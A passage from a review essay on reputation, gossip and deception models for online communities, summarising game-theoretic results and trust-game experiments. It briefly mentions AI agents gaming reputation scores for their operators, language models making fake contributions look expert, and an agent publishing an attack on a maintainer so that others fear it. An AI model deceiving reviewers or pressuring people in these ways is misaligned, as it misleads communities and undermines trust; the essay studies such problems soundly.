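This is the earlier stability condition with one extra factor. An observer who shares the donor's good opinion approves of the help, and one who doesn't share it disapproves, so the extra factor is the difference between the probability of agreement, h_G, and the probability of disagreement, 1 − h_G. With b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.05, the condition requires h_G to exceed 68.5%, but h_G is only 50% when each observer judges alone.

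Having everyone watch the same events doesn't necessarily solve this. Murase and Hilbe found that when everyone observed every interaction, with an error rate of 2%, h_G was about 98% under simple standing but still 50% under stern judging. Stern judging was unstable at any ratio of b to c, and simple standing was stable only when b was less than about twice c. An open edit history is therefore not enough if people interpret it through their existing opinions of those involved.

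### How much gossip is enough

People can also come to agree in their opinions by talking. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much talk this requires. In their model, each observer judges each donor on one randomly chosen interaction. The observers then gossip, and the two steps repeat until reputations settle. Players then copy whichever strategy earns more: always helping, always refusing or discriminating.

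Gossip takes one of two forms. In each round of peer gossip, every member of a population of N replaces her opinion of a person with that of a randomly chosen member. Any two members have a 1/N chance of copying the same member, after which they agree. Over T rounds, the share of pairs who disagree is therefore multiplied by (1 − 1/N)ᵀ, which is close to e^(−τ), where τ = T/N.

In single-source gossip, everyone can consult the same member, chosen at random for that period. Each person adopts the source's opinion with probability Q and otherwise keeps her own. Two people both consult the source with probability Q², and then they agree, so disagreement shrinks by a factor of 1 − Q². Both forms have the same effect when

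e^(−τ) = 1 − Q².

If τ is 1, for instance, Q is about 80%.

Without gossip, stern judging always gives way to refusers in this model, whatever b and c are. Discriminators can hold their ground only if b/c is above the minimum required with a shared record and τ exceeds a threshold. Writing x for b/c, and leaving out failed attempts to help, the threshold is

τ* = ln{[2 − x/(x − 1/(2(1 − μ)))] × x/(x − 1/(1 − 2μ))}.

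Murase and Hilbe derived the same threshold and showed that it also protects discriminators against every other action rule. Their conditions also apply to simple standing. The table gives the results for an error rate of 5%.

| b/c | Stern judging: minimum Q | Stern judging: rounds of peer gossip among 1,000 people | Simple standing: minimum Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 81% | 1,080 | 57% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 570 | 36% |
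| 3 | 45% | 220 | 77% |
| 5 | 34% | 130 | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 60 | 94% |

Under stern judging, less gossip is needed as helping becomes more valuable, but some is always necessary. More frequent mistakes increase the amount needed. When b/c is 3, raising the error rate from 5% to 20% increases the minimum Q from 45% to 63%.

Simple standing shows the opposite pattern over most of the range because it faces a different threat. Its followers can resist refusers with little or no gossip unless b/c is close to 1, but they are vulnerable to people who help everyone. If Alice refuses to help someone she considers bad, an observer who disagrees will think less of her, whereas helping never harms her reputation. The more a good reputation is worth, the stronger the incentive to help even people who seem bad. Those who help everyone do no direct harm, but refusers can replace them, as the simulations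 of the leading eight showed.

A stable norm can again leave many people with bad reputations. At the 45% threshold for stern judging, only 61% of opinions are good. This share rises to 88% when Q is 80%, and to 95% when everyone consults the source.

### What this means for a central rating

The score a platform displays beside a username works much like a single source of gossip. If b is three times c, stern judging becomes stable once people rely on the score for 45% of their opinions, so not everyone has to trust it. But Q measures how often people adopt the score as their own opinion, so a visible score that nobody acts on contributes nothing.

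The required Q doesn't depend on the size of the community, but the required amount of peer gossip grows with it. The 220 rounds needed among 1,000 people become 220,000 among a million, all before people form fresh opinions. Kawakatsu and colleagues note that in an infinite population no finite amount of peer gossip would change the level of agreement. A small project can probably keep its members' opinions aligned through conversation, but a large site needs some common source.

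Several shared sources of reputations may not be enough to sustain cooperation. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) divided a population into groups that each shared one set of reputations. As the number of groups grew, cooperation became vulnerable to refusers under stern judging and shunning, but not under simple standing. With K equal groups, a donor and an observer share a record with probability 1/K, which replaces Q² in the gossip formula. By this estimate, if b/c is 3 and the error rate is 5%, stern judging can survive four groups but not five. The study also found that stern judging tolerates more groups when people interact mainly within their own. A site whose subcommunities keep separate lists of trusted contributors is therefore at greatest risk where members of different subcommunities often work together.

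A central rating also spreads its mistakes to everyone who consults it. A contributor with an undeserved bad label can still get help from people who don't consult the source, but if everyone does, she loses all help from discriminators until her next assessment. The model limits the damage by drawing a new source for each period of gossip, and that source is no more error-prone than anyone else. A platform, however, keeps the same rating system for years, so a persistent flaw would affect everyone.

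This conflicts with the needs of a community trying to find out what is true. Copied opinions add little evidence, as Kuhle's model showed, yet cooperation in the gossip model depends on copying. A site could address this by collecting independent judgments first and then publishing a combined rating, so that members act on a common record drawn from many separate observations.

### When gossip is noisy or biased

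In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, each listener turns a good report into a bad one with probability u, and a bad report into a good one with probability v. When u and v are equal, these changes increase the amount of gossip needed to sustain cooperation. Even unlimited gossip can't fully offset them, because they also raise the minimum benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c).

Bias has less predictable effects. The study kept the total noise, u + v, fixed and varied the split between u and v, with b/c at 5. Under stern judging, a bias toward good reports always reduced the amount of gossip needed. With little noise (u + v of 0.5% in a population of 100), a bias toward bad reports always increased it. With more noise (2% or 3.5%), a slight bias toward bad reports increased the amount needed, but a strong one reduced it. A strong bias in either direction could even work better than perfectly accurate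 gossip, because people come to agree sooner when nearly all the errors in their reports go the same way.

Under simple standing and shunning, the stronger the negative bias, the harder it was to keep refusers out. Neither norm distinguishes between helping and refusing a bad recipient, so more bad labels only make people less willing to help. A site that doesn't know which norm its members apply would be safer with ratings that err on the generous side. Such ratings differ from private forgiveness, which was found to be harmful, because people pass on the generous report and others adopt it, whereas private forgiveness leaves everyone else's opinion unchanged.

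The model assumes that everyone has the same bias and applies it to everyone alike, and that nobody chooses what to report for personal gain. It may describe a community where reviewers hesitate to give low ratings, but not one where some members praise their friends and disparage their rivals.

### Who does the reporting

Gossip takes no effort in these models, but writing a useful review takes time. Members who never write one can still rely on other people's, so reporting is itself a cooperation problem. Fernando Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Francisco Santos found in 2018 that few norms can sustain cooperation when reporting lowers the reporter's payoff.

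*Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) studies a closely related problem, in which players avoid paying for the assessment system. Without a countermeasure, they easily destabilize cooperation. The proposed solution is to assign a bad reputation in advance to anyone who doesn't pay, so that discriminators refuse to help them. A code project could do something similar by giving priority to submissions from people who review others' work. However, a member could earn that priority by submitting chatbot reviews without checking them.

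AI agents could also affect how much a site's members agree. Suppose a share a of the members are agents that all consult the same record, while everyone else judges alone. A randomly chosen donor and observer are both agents with probability a², so average disagreement falls as much as it would if Q were equal to a. But the agents would agree mainly with each other, and people would still disagree among themselves and with the agents. The thresholds in the table apply when everyone is equally likely to consult the source, so they don't show whether cooperation would be stable in this mixed population.

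Alexandre Pires and Fernando Santos have modeled populations of people and artificial agents in which the agents reduce the harm done by disagreement. They assume that the agents follow a fixed strategy of helping recipients with good reputations and refusing those with bad ones, even when another strategy would earn more. A platform could perhaps build and run such agents itself, but an agent whose operator wants to raise an account's score has no reason to behave that way.

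## Models in which agents lie about others or about what they contribute

In the models so far, every false report comes from an accident or a bias that everybody shares. A liar chooses what to report, and others may copy her if lying works. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* (Wu, Számadó and colleagues, 2021) stresses this difference. Models of honest error usually set a fixed error rate, whereas the number of liars depends on how well they do, so even a few liars can multiply.

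Theorists have mostly studied two kinds of lie separately: misreporting what others have done and passing off worthless contributions as real ones.

### Lies that cost the liar nothing

Számadó and colleagues started from a 2009 model by Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak that combines private assessment with peer gossip. Players in the original model answered honestly apart from occasional mistakes. Számadó and colleagues gave each of 100 players one of four signalling strategies:

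- Report what you believe.
- Call everyone good.
- Call everyone bad.
- Report the opposite of what you believe.

At the start, 80% of players reported honestly and 80% followed the cooperative action rule that went with the norm. The rest had random strategies. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by between 1 and 5. Under image scoring and shunning, players punished bad recipients rather than only refusing to help them, lowering their own payoff by 1 and the recipient's by 4. The study ran each norm 100 times at each of 17 benefit levels, for a total of 1,700 runs per norm, and counted the runs in which cooperation survived for 10,000 generations.

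| Norm | Runs that survived, 80% honest and cooperative at the start | Runs that survived, 90% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 96 | 107 |
| Shunning | 89 | 105 |
| Image scoring | 2 | 2 |
| Stern judging | 0 | 0 |

Even under the best norm, about 94% of runs failed, although a run only had to keep cooperation above 5% to survive. Raising the punishment from 4 to 6 increased the number of surviving runs under shunning to 120 and made no difference under image scoring. The totals include runs in which the benefit was barely larger than the cost, where reputation could hardly have worked. But under stern judging, cooperation collapsed in every run, even with a benefit of 5.

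A short calculation shows how liars damage a system that depends on talk. Suppose a share d of members report the opposite of what they believe, and in each round every member replaces her opinion of Bob with what a randomly chosen member tells her. If a share x of members thought well of Bob before the round, the share afterwards is

(1 − d)x + d(1 − x).

If d is 10% and 95% of members start with a good opinion of Bob, that share falls to 65% after five rounds and 55% after ten. Over the same rounds, the share who think well of a free rider rises from 5% to 35% and then 45%. Talk that would have brought honest members into agreement instead makes Bob and the free rider almost impossible to tell apart. Honest members add to this by passing on lies they believe.

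Random noise that reversed 10% of reports would do the same damage, but nothing in the model keeps the share of liars at 10%. Reporting doesn't affect the reporter's payoff, so liars earn as much as honest reporters and their numbers drift at random. Számadó and colleagues also found that the mix of signalling strategies looked random after cooperation had collapsed. The earlier stability inequality gives a rough estimate of how far lying can spread before reputation stops rewarding help. With b = 3, c = 1 and an error rate of 5%, the limit is about 31% of reports reversed, even if people hear each label only once at second hand.

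The study found that nothing in the standard model rewards honesty, but it did not show that lying is advantageous. Even a small loss for each lie would favor honest reporters, while a small gain would favor liars. Számadó and colleagues write that honesty could be favored by a shared interest between reporter and listener, a suitable cost attached to signals, or a way for listeners to check what they hear. The standard theory excludes all three because it assumes that signals cost nothing and that they pass between strangers who never meet again. Working communities are less anonymous than that, so these remedies are worth examining.

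### Asking more than one source

Számadó and colleagues discuss a 2004 model by Mayuko Nakamaru and Masakado Kawata in which some players lie about their own record. When players interacted many times in each period, they could compare rumors with experience, and cooperative strategies held out against the liars. When they interacted only a few times, the liars became more common. Players who spread good reports only about people they had dealt with themselves could also resist the liars.

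Asking several members and following the majority lowers the chance of a false answer when most members are honest and they answer independently. If 20% of members reverse their reports, someone who asks one member gets a false answer 20% of the time. This falls to 10% if she asks three and to 6% if she asks five. But cross-checking makes a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many accounts, more effective once the attacker supplies most of the answers. If the attacker's accounts supply 60% of the answers, all of them false, asking three sources instead of one raises the chance of a false answer from 60% to 65%.

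The checkers' reports might also be false, a problem Számadó and colleagues call "second order honesty". If someone says that a reviewer lied, others have to decide whether to believe that report too. The problem recurs until somebody can test a claim without relying on another report, for example by running the code.

People may not behave as the calculation suggests, either. In a laboratory experiment, Samu and Takács (2021) found that being able to cross-check did not maintain cooperation overall (*Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*).

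### What a reporter has at stake

Most reporters care at least a little about what happens to the people involved. Wu and colleagues model this with three parties: a gossiper, a receiver who hears the report and a target whom the report concerns. The gossiper's payoff is

r × (receiver's payoff) + t × (target's payoff),

where r and t are her stakes in the other two. A stake is positive if she benefits when that person does well, as with a friend, and negative if she suffers, as with a rival. She knows what the target is like, the receiver believes whatever she says, and she reports honestly if doing so brings her a higher payoff than lying.

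She tells the truth if honesty helps those she wants to help and harms those she wants to harm, and she lies if it does the reverse in both cases. When honesty would serve her aims for one person but work against her aims for the other, she has to compare the sizes of the effects. Misjudging them makes little difference unless lying and telling the truth are almost equally good for her aims.

When the rule is applied to a single act of help, a good report leads the receiver to give up c so that the target gains b, which changes the gossiper's payoff by tb − rc. She calls the target good if this change is positive and bad if it is negative. The receiver can therefore learn from her report where her sympathies lie, but nothing about what the target has done. Accurate labels are valuable because they guide other people's later decisions, which a model of one encounter leaves out.

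Honesty is easier to sustain when the receiver needs the information herself. Suppose a reader is choosing a software tool. A sound tool is worth 1 to her and an unsound one −2, and the maker earns 1 if she adopts it. A reviewer has a stake of r = 0.1 in the reader's payoff and a stake of t in the maker's earnings. He will praise a sound tool if t is above −0.1 and warn against an unsound one if t is below 0.2, so he is honest about both when t is between those values. With the same r, a reviewer who receives 30% of the maker's earnings will praise everything, and a competitor with t = −0.15 will condemn everything. A reviewer with no stake in either party has no reason to prefer the truth, as in Számadó and colleagues' model.

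This suggests that a site should look for reviewers who care about readers and have little stake in the person under review. If it only excludes reviewers with conflicts of interest, it could be left with people or agents who do not care whether their reviews are right. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (2022) draws a similar conclusion from simulations in which what gossipers say depends on their motives as well as on what the target did.

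### Reputations for reporters

A community can also put liars' reputations at risk by keeping track of who reports accurately. *How online misinformation works* (2025) argues that people already do this informally, remembering who is reliable and treating lies differently from honest mistakes when they judge someone's reputation.

The penalty needed to deter a liar grows with the size of his audience. The reviewer with a 30% share gains 0.3 from each reader who adopts an unsound tool but loses 0.2 from the damage to that reader, so he nets 0.1 per reader, or 100 if 1,000 readers believe him. If he has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, only the loss of a reputation worth more than 1,000 to him would deter him, and an account he can replace in a minute is worth far less.

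A system can also punish liars without rewarding honest reporters. Fonseca and Peters report in *Is It Costly to Deceive?* that people are good at detecting gossipers' lies but may not reward honesty. If so, an honest reporter only avoids a penalty, which gives her little reason to spend time on reports.

Deceivers can also use reputations for honesty to choose whom to talk to. In *Learned Insignificance of Credibility Signs*, simulated agents form opinions about how honest the others are. Ordinary agents sometimes lie in favor of themselves and their friends and against their enemies. "Manipulative" agents lie consistently. They prefer to start conversations with agents they consider dishonest, and they always choose the partner as the topic, which would suit flattery. If a community published honesty scores, such an agent could choose its partners without forming its own opinions of them.

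### Why gossipers can prosper

Telling either lies or the truth about others requires an agent to make the effort to share information. According to Számadó and colleagues, Suzuki and Kimura found in 2013 that any loss of payoff from building reputations, however small, prevented reputation systems from evolving. In *Explaining the evolution of gossip*, Xinyue Pan, Vincent Hsiao, Dana Nau and Michele Gelfand (2024) propose a reason why gossipers might do well despite such losses.

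*Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation* (2026), a research brief from CDDRL, a Stanford University center, describes a model in which agents play a game where each can give up 1 to provide the other with 3. Agents learn about each other by playing and by listening to gossip. Each agent either gossips or stays silent, and follows one of six cooperation strategies, three of which matter most. "Exploitive" agents cooperate only with partners they believe they cannot easily take advantage of. "Virtuous" agents cooperate with those they expect to cooperate. "Opportunists" cooperate only with gossipers, because gossipers will tell others how they behaved.

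By the end, 90% of agents gossiped and 78% cooperated. Exploitive agents made up 57% of the population and opportunists 18%, so most of this cooperation came from agents who would have taken advantage of others if they could. Gossipers did well because opportunists treated them better than they treated silent agents, and opportunists did well because gossipers told others about their good behavior.

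When agents could spread information but not adjust their behavior toward gossipers, gossiping brought no personal benefit and did not spread. *The Role of Gossip in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Pan, 2021), a thesis that became part of the later study, reports that without reputation management, the proportion of gossipers dropped sharply when the payoff deduction for gossiping was just 1% of that for cooperating. With reputation management, a substantial proportion remained even at 5%.

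The model explains why people report but not why they report truthfully. Pan writes that agents in the thesis always gossip honestly and leaves intentional inaccuracy to future work. Nau attached a similar condition to the published study in Maryland Today's *Can't Stand Gossip?*, where he said that gossip can be very useful "assuming the information is honest". Liars may gain the same advantage as honest gossipers. If maintainers treat an agent gently because they fear what it will publish about them, the agent benefits whether or not its posts are true. After the attack on Shambaugh, other maintainers had some reason to fear similar attacks.

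Pan found that honest gossip could also reduce cooperation if agents gave uninformed reports as much weight as well-informed ones. Gossipers did best when agents had many neighbors, met and talked often, and seldom moved. A website where accounts come and go has few of these conditions.

### Contributors who only pretend to share

In Sarkadi and colleagues' model, agents can lie about what they contribute. Groups of five from a population of 100 play a common-pool game like the one described earlier, with contributions of 1 and a multiplier of three. Agents can also stay out and receive 0.3. Open free riders contribute nothing, and punishers can fine them. Deceivers also contribute nothing but look like contributors, so ordinary punishers don't fine them.

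Every simulation began with a population of open free riders. Without deceivers, agents who individually punished free riders grew to more than 99% of the population. When Sarkadi and colleagues added deceivers that no agent could detect, free riders made up about 62% of the population and cooperators about 20%, while the other 19% stayed out. Slightly more than half of the free riders were open about it, so deception also increased open free riding.

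Sarkadi and colleagues then introduced investigators and compared several ways to organize them. In the table, "central" punishers put resources into a common enforcement system in advance, while "individual" punishers act case by case after each game. When agents compare themselves with another agent whose strategy has a higher payoff, they always copy it under strong imitation and are only more likely to copy it under weaker imitation. "Cooperators" includes all punishers and investigators, since they contribute too.

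| Policing arrangement | Cooperators, strong imitation | Free riders, strong imitation | Cooperators, weaker imitation | Free riders, weaker imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishers, no investigators | 20% | 62% | 19% | 62% |
| Central punishers and separate investigators | 19% | 59% | 19% | 59% |
| Individual punishers and separate investigators | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Central punishers who also investigate | 13% | 60% | 14% | 60% |
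| Individual punishers who also investigate | 77% | 16% | 28% | 49% |

Only the last arrangement restored cooperation, and only under strong imitation. Even then, outcomes varied widely between runs. Agents who did both jobs averaged 74% of the population, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The paper presents this success as evidence for decentralized, case-by-case regulation. The result is encouraging for communities where ordinary members check each other's work, but the variation between runs is an important qualification, since people on a real site seldom see exactly what others earn or change strategy so readily.

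The cost formulas help explain why detection has to be so widespread. A deceiver's cost has two parts:

- the number of agents to fool × (1 − trust) × (1 − skill)
- the number of investigators × (1 − skill) × 0.8

Trust is the share of the population that isn't openly free riding, and skill measures how well the deceiver communicates. Both parts are multiplied by 4/99 because an agent meets only four of the other 99 in a game. Suppose the population includes ten open free riders and 20 investigators, nobody stays out, and skill is 0.5, the value in the main simulations. Deceiving then reduces an agent's payoff by about 0.5 per game, compared with slightly more than 1 for contributing honestly. An agent would do better by contributing only if more than half the population investigated.

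Investigators lose more of their payoff when few agents investigate. Each one gives up 0.5 for every cooperator or deceiver it might have to examine and another 0.5, multiplied by 1 − skill, to punish each deceiver. With 70 cooperators and ten deceivers, this comes to about 1.7 per game, which is more than the contribution, and most of it goes to examining honest agents. A tax on cooperators covers only a small part of the loss when there are so many agents to examine. When nearly all agents investigate, fewer remain to examine, so each investigator loses less. This may be why investigators can stay dominant in a population more easily than they can become dominant.

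The effects of taxes and penalties also depended on who punished and who investigated. Without investigators, raising the tax that supports punishers increased deception. When individual agents did both jobs, a higher tax increased the number of these agents, and larger penalties for deception promoted cooperation. When central punishers did the investigating, the penalty helped only once it exceeded 800, a thousand times its usual value.

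### When deceivers become too skilled

Sarkadi and colleagues found that deception becomes evolutionarily stable when the deceiver's skill is at its maximum, whether or not individual agents investigate. This is because both parts of the deceiver's cost contain the factor 1 − skill, so at maximum skill the cost is zero, however many investigators there are.

Deceivers can do better than contributors even before that point. If one deceiver faces 99 investigators and there are no open free riders, it loses 3.2 × (1 − skill) per game. With skill at 0.5, it loses 1.6, which is more than the contribution of 1, so it does worse than those who contribute. With skill at 0.75, it loses only 0.8 and does better than they do. Deceiving becomes the better choice at a skill just below 0.7. A larger penalty can raise this threshold, but no penalty affects deceivers who are never caught.

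Language models plausibly raise this kind of skill, since fluent writing no longer shows that the writer knows the subject. But in the model, skill depends on the methods investigators use. A chatbot's answer may read like an expert's and still fail when somebody runs its code. The model suggests that a community whose reviewers judge mainly by style is at risk, and that adding more such reviewers will not help much.

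### The price of checking

Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, use a smaller model, the Deceiver's Game, which makes the role of checking costs easier to see. It has three strategies. Deceivers try to make others believe something false, truth-tellers communicate honestly without checking anyone, and investigators communicate honestly and check what they hear. The game has four parameters:

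- β, what a deceiver gains by fooling a truth-teller
- θ, the cost of deceiving
- γ, the cost of checking
- ε, the "exposure penalty"

Payoffs measure one agent's advantage over the other, so one gains what the other loses. In the main simulations with fixed agents, β = 0.5, γ = 0.25, θ = 0.4 and ε = 0. A deceiver who meets a truth-teller gains β − θ = 0.10. An investigator who meets a deceiver gains θ − γ = 0.15. A truth-teller who meets an investigator gains γ = 0.25, because only the investigator gives up anything to check. Each strategy therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors.

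In a mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, all three strategies earn the same at 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators. A deceiver, for instance, gains 0.10 in 30% of its meetings and loses 0.15 in 20%, which cancel out. The population doesn't usually settle at this point. When there are few deceivers, checking isn't worthwhile and investigators turn into truth-tellers. Deceivers then spread again by exploiting the truth-tellers, checking becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats. Song and colleagues observed such cycles in mixed populations and on networks.

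With no exposure penalty, the shares at the balance point are

- deceivers: γ/β
- truth-tellers: (θ − γ)/β
- investigators: (β − θ)/β

The share of deceivers depends on the cost of checking and the gain from a successful deception. The cost of deceiving doesn't affect it, as long as θ is between γ and β. Raising that cost instead lets some investigators become truth-tellers, because the community needs less checking to keep deceivers under control.

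The next table shows how the balance point shifts when one parameter changes. The last row replaces the paper's exposure penalty with a fine of 0.15, which a deceiver loses to any investigator it meets.

| Change from the main example | Deceivers | Truth-tellers | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Checking costs half as much (γ = 0.125) | 25% | 55% | 20% |
| Deceiving costs less (θ = 0.3) | 50% | 10% | 40% |
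| Exposure penalty of 0.8 (ε = 0.8) | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| Fine of 0.15 for exposed deceivers | 38% | 46% | 15% |

When deception becomes easier, half the population still deceives, but twice as many agents have to investigate. Reviewers make a similar complaint about spending their time sorting through plausible submissions. If θ falls below γ, deceivers beat both investigators and truth-tellers, and nothing in the game limits them. An AI tool that makes faking easier therefore does the most harm when checking stays as hard as before. Tools that make checking easier reduce deception directly.

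The row for the exposure penalty looks wrong because of the paper's formula, which gives a deceiver who meets an investigator γ − θ − ε(γ − θ), or (1 − ε)(γ − θ). When θ is larger than γ, as in this example, γ − θ is a loss, and a larger ε reduces that loss. With ε at 0.8, the deceiver loses only 0.03 instead of 0.15. The term works as a penalty only when deceiving costs less than checking.

Song and colleagues found that raising ε moved the population toward deceivers and investigators without stabilizing truth-telling, and they concluded that exposure penalties alone do not remove the cycles. In the formula, however, raising ε lowers the penalty for getting caught, so the shift toward deception is to be expected and is not evidence against punishing exposed deceivers. The fine in the last row reduces the share of deceivers from 50% to 38%, although the cycle remains.

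### Checks that can go wrong

Investigators in the Deceiver's Game never make mistakes. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, by Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, drops this assumption in a model of companies that make safe or unsafe AI products. Users can adopt every product, refuse them all, follow a free but random recommendation, or pay for a report that is right with probability q. A reader faces the same choices on a site where they can trust every answer, ignore them all or pay for a check.

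Making a product safe costs the company c_c, and each adoption brings it b_c. If all users rely on the paid reports, the company does better with a safe product when (2q − 1)b_c > c_c. This matches the stability condition for stern judging and simple standing with a shared record if the error rate is 1 − q.

The weak point is that users have to keep paying for reports. Suppose a safe product is worth 1 to a user, an unsafe one does damage of 2, and a report is right 90% of the time and costs 0.1. Paying for reports is then better than adopting every product only while fewer than about 89% of products are safe. If a report costs 0.35, the limit drops to 76%. Above the limit, users stop paying, and companies can again sell unsafe products without losing customers.

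In simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, users who refused everything and users who followed random recommendations soon became rare. The rest alternated between paying for reports and adopting blindly, while companies alternated between safe and unsafe products. Cooperation could reach high levels, but it broke down if the reports were too unreliable, if a report cost more than roughly 0.35 in the model's units, or if safety cost more than about 0.25. More expensive reports also had to be more accurate to work.

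### Agents that never change strategy

In both models, agents check less once checking has worked. Song and colleagues tested whether agents that never change strategy could break the cycle. They placed 900 agents on three kinds of network and made some of them permanent truth-tellers or investigators. The others, which the paper calls adaptive, tended to copy agents that earned more.

Fixed truth-tellers increased deception among the adaptive agents over a broad range, while fixed investigators increased truth-telling. The table gives the highest level reached on each network and the share of fixed agents at which it occurred.

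| Network | Deceivers, with fixed truth-tellers | Truth-tellers, with fixed investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice (each agent has four neighbors) | 85%, with 13% fixed | 66%, with 29% fixed |
| Scale-free (a few agents have many connections) | 89%, with 2% fixed | 74%, with 1% fixed |
| Fully connected | 70%, with 30% fixed | 80%, with 20% fixed |

The payoffs explain the results for the fully connected population. Deceiving has a higher payoff than investigating whenever truth-tellers make up more than 30% of the population. Normally, deceivers would then exploit truth-tellers and reduce their number, but the fixed truth-tellers remain, so deceivers can keep exploiting them. Investigators disappear, and deceivers take over among the adaptive agents.

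Truth-telling has a higher payoff than deceiving whenever investigators make up more than 20% of all agents. Ordinary investigators would stop checking once few deceivers were left, but fixed investigators keep checking, so deception stays unprofitable. Below 20%, fixed investigators may mainly replace agents who would have investigated anyway.

Song and colleagues also conclude that more fixed agents are not always better, since the effects peaked and then declined. At least in the fully connected population, this may be partly due to how they counted. They describe the percentages as shares of the adaptive agents. Yet the two peaks, 70% with 30% fixed agents and 80% with 20%, are exactly what they would have found if every adaptive agent had adopted the strategy and the percentages were shares of the whole population. The later decline would then reflect only the smaller number of adaptive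 agents left to count. On the lattice and the scale-free network, the peaks are lower than the adaptive agents' share of the population, so this explanation doesn't settle what happened there.

The fixed agents that the paper calls AI don't reason better than the others, remember more or check more accurately, and a stubborn person would have the same effect in the model. The results are therefore weak evidence about any particular AI system. They do suggest a difference between two kinds of bot a platform might run. A bot that only posts correct answers resembles a fixed truth-teller, while one that tests other contributors' answers and publicly challenges the false ones is closer to a fixed investigator.

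The first kind of bot might not backfire on a real site. In the game, fixed truth-tellers encourage deception because deceivers gain by fooling them, but a bot that ignores what others post cannot be fooled in the same way. Its correct answers might also help readers recognize false ones, an effect the game leaves out.

The second kind would make mistakes, unlike the investigators in the game. An investigator in the game loses 0.25 in every meeting with a truth-teller, and a fixed investigator keeps investigating only because its strategy can't change. On a real site, somebody would have to keep paying for checks through long periods when the checks found almost nothing wrong.

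## Laboratory experiments with people

The models in the preceding sections assume a rule for how players judge each other. An experiment can show which rule people use and whether they lie when lying would earn them money. The model by Számadó and colleagues, in which deceit destroyed cooperation, could not be used to answer either question, because it fixed the norm in advance and gave players no reason to lie.

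The experiments with adults described here were limited in scale, mostly using groups of six to 20 people in sessions that typically took about an hour. They couldn't test what happens when someone spends two years building trust before abusing it, or when a rumor reaches a million readers. Participants also needed no expertise to judge a partner, because the computer displayed exactly how much the partner had given, whereas someone reading a programming answer may be unable to tell whether it works.

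### Gossip when nobody gains by lying

Milinski describes an early test in which eight groups of ten Swiss students, using pseudonyms, decided whether to give up 2 francs so that another student would receive 4. Everyone could see the recipient's past choices. In seven of the eight groups, the students who received money had better records of giving than those who received none.

Reputation can also keep people contributing to a common pool, as long as they expect to need a good reputation later. In another experiment that Milinski reviews, groups of six alternated between rounds in which they could contribute to a pool and rounds in which they could help individuals. Participants who had not contributed received less help, and contributions stayed high. Contributions collapsed once the experimenters announced that only pool rounds remained. This result supports rewarding contributions to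 shared knowledge with individual favors.

A follow-up gave each participant two pseudonyms, one of which carried over into the helping game. Across 20 groups of six, people contributed much more under that name than under the other, which worked like a throwaway account.

In these experiments, the computer supplied an accurate record, but Fonseca and Peters (2017), in *Will Any Gossip Do?*, let participants supply the record themselves. They recruited 288 people, 72 for each of four treatments, and divided them into groups of six investors and six agents. In each of 15 rounds, an investor received 10 units of money and could send any amount to an agent. The experimenters multiplied the transfer by three or six, depending on the agent's type, and the agent could return any amount. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness.

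| Treatment | What the next investor learned about the agent | Trust by the last third of the session | Share that agents returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Message | Nothing | Lowest | Lowest |
| Truth | The computer's record of the last round | Higher | About twice as high |
| Gossip | The previous investor's report | About the same as Truth | About the same as Truth |
| Inaccurate | A report with a 50% chance of being meant for someone else | Not clearly above No Message | Between No Message and Gossip |

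Investors earned no money by lying, yet about 20% of their reports contained at least one false statement. Carelessness explains only part of this, since 11% to 12% of individual statements were false when investors wrote to each other, compared with 4% when they wrote to the experimenter. Among the investors who admitted lying, 53% said they had exaggerated to punish untrustworthy agents. When an agent had returned a tenth or less, 31% of reports made the agent's behavior look even worse than it was.

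Investors seemed to allow for this, since at the start an agent's reported record influenced them about two and a half times as much when it came from the computer as when it came from another investor. Agents nevertheless returned just as much under gossip as under the computer's reports. Misdirected reports did more damage because they were often wrong about good and bad agents alike. Agents clearly returned more with highly inaccurate gossip than with none, but the tests of trust in the later rounds showed no clear difference between the two. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes trust as greater with the inaccurate gossip.

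Gossip may also have a lasting effect. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, participants who had been able to gossip sent an average of 7.9 points in a later trust game, compared with 6.4 for those who had not. They also returned 40% of what they received, compared with 32%. An earlier opportunity to punish made no significant difference.

### Gossip when lying pays

Peters and Fonseca (2020), in *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, ran a similar trust game with 320 people in 20 groups of 16, this time tripling every transfer. In half of the groups, investors belonged to two teams that competed for a bonus of five Australian dollars each, so an investor could gain by misleading a member of the other team.

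In the competing groups, 43% of reports to the other team were false, compared with 20% of reports within a team. Without competition, about 20% of reports were false, whoever received them. Investors in competing groups gave less weight to reports, especially those from the other team. Yet competition did not significantly change the share that agents returned of what they received (34%, compared with 37% without competition), and trust did not fall either.

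A rough calculation shows that the agents' incentives had changed more than their behavior. Investors who sent anything sent about seven tokens on average, which tripled to 21, so an agent who returned half gave up 10.5. Without competition, a report that an agent had returned half instead of nothing led the next investor to send 5.2 more tokens, worth 15.5 to the agent after tripling. With competition, the increase was worth 10.2 if the report came from the investor's own team and 5.1 if it came from the other team. Each report covered a single round, so under competition an agent who returned half gave up more than they gained from the report, even if they planned to keep everything in the next round.

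Agents never saw the reports, and the experimenters did not tell them about the contest. They might have become less trustworthy with more time or information, so the result is less reassuring for a public site, where contributors can learn that reviewers have reasons to lie.

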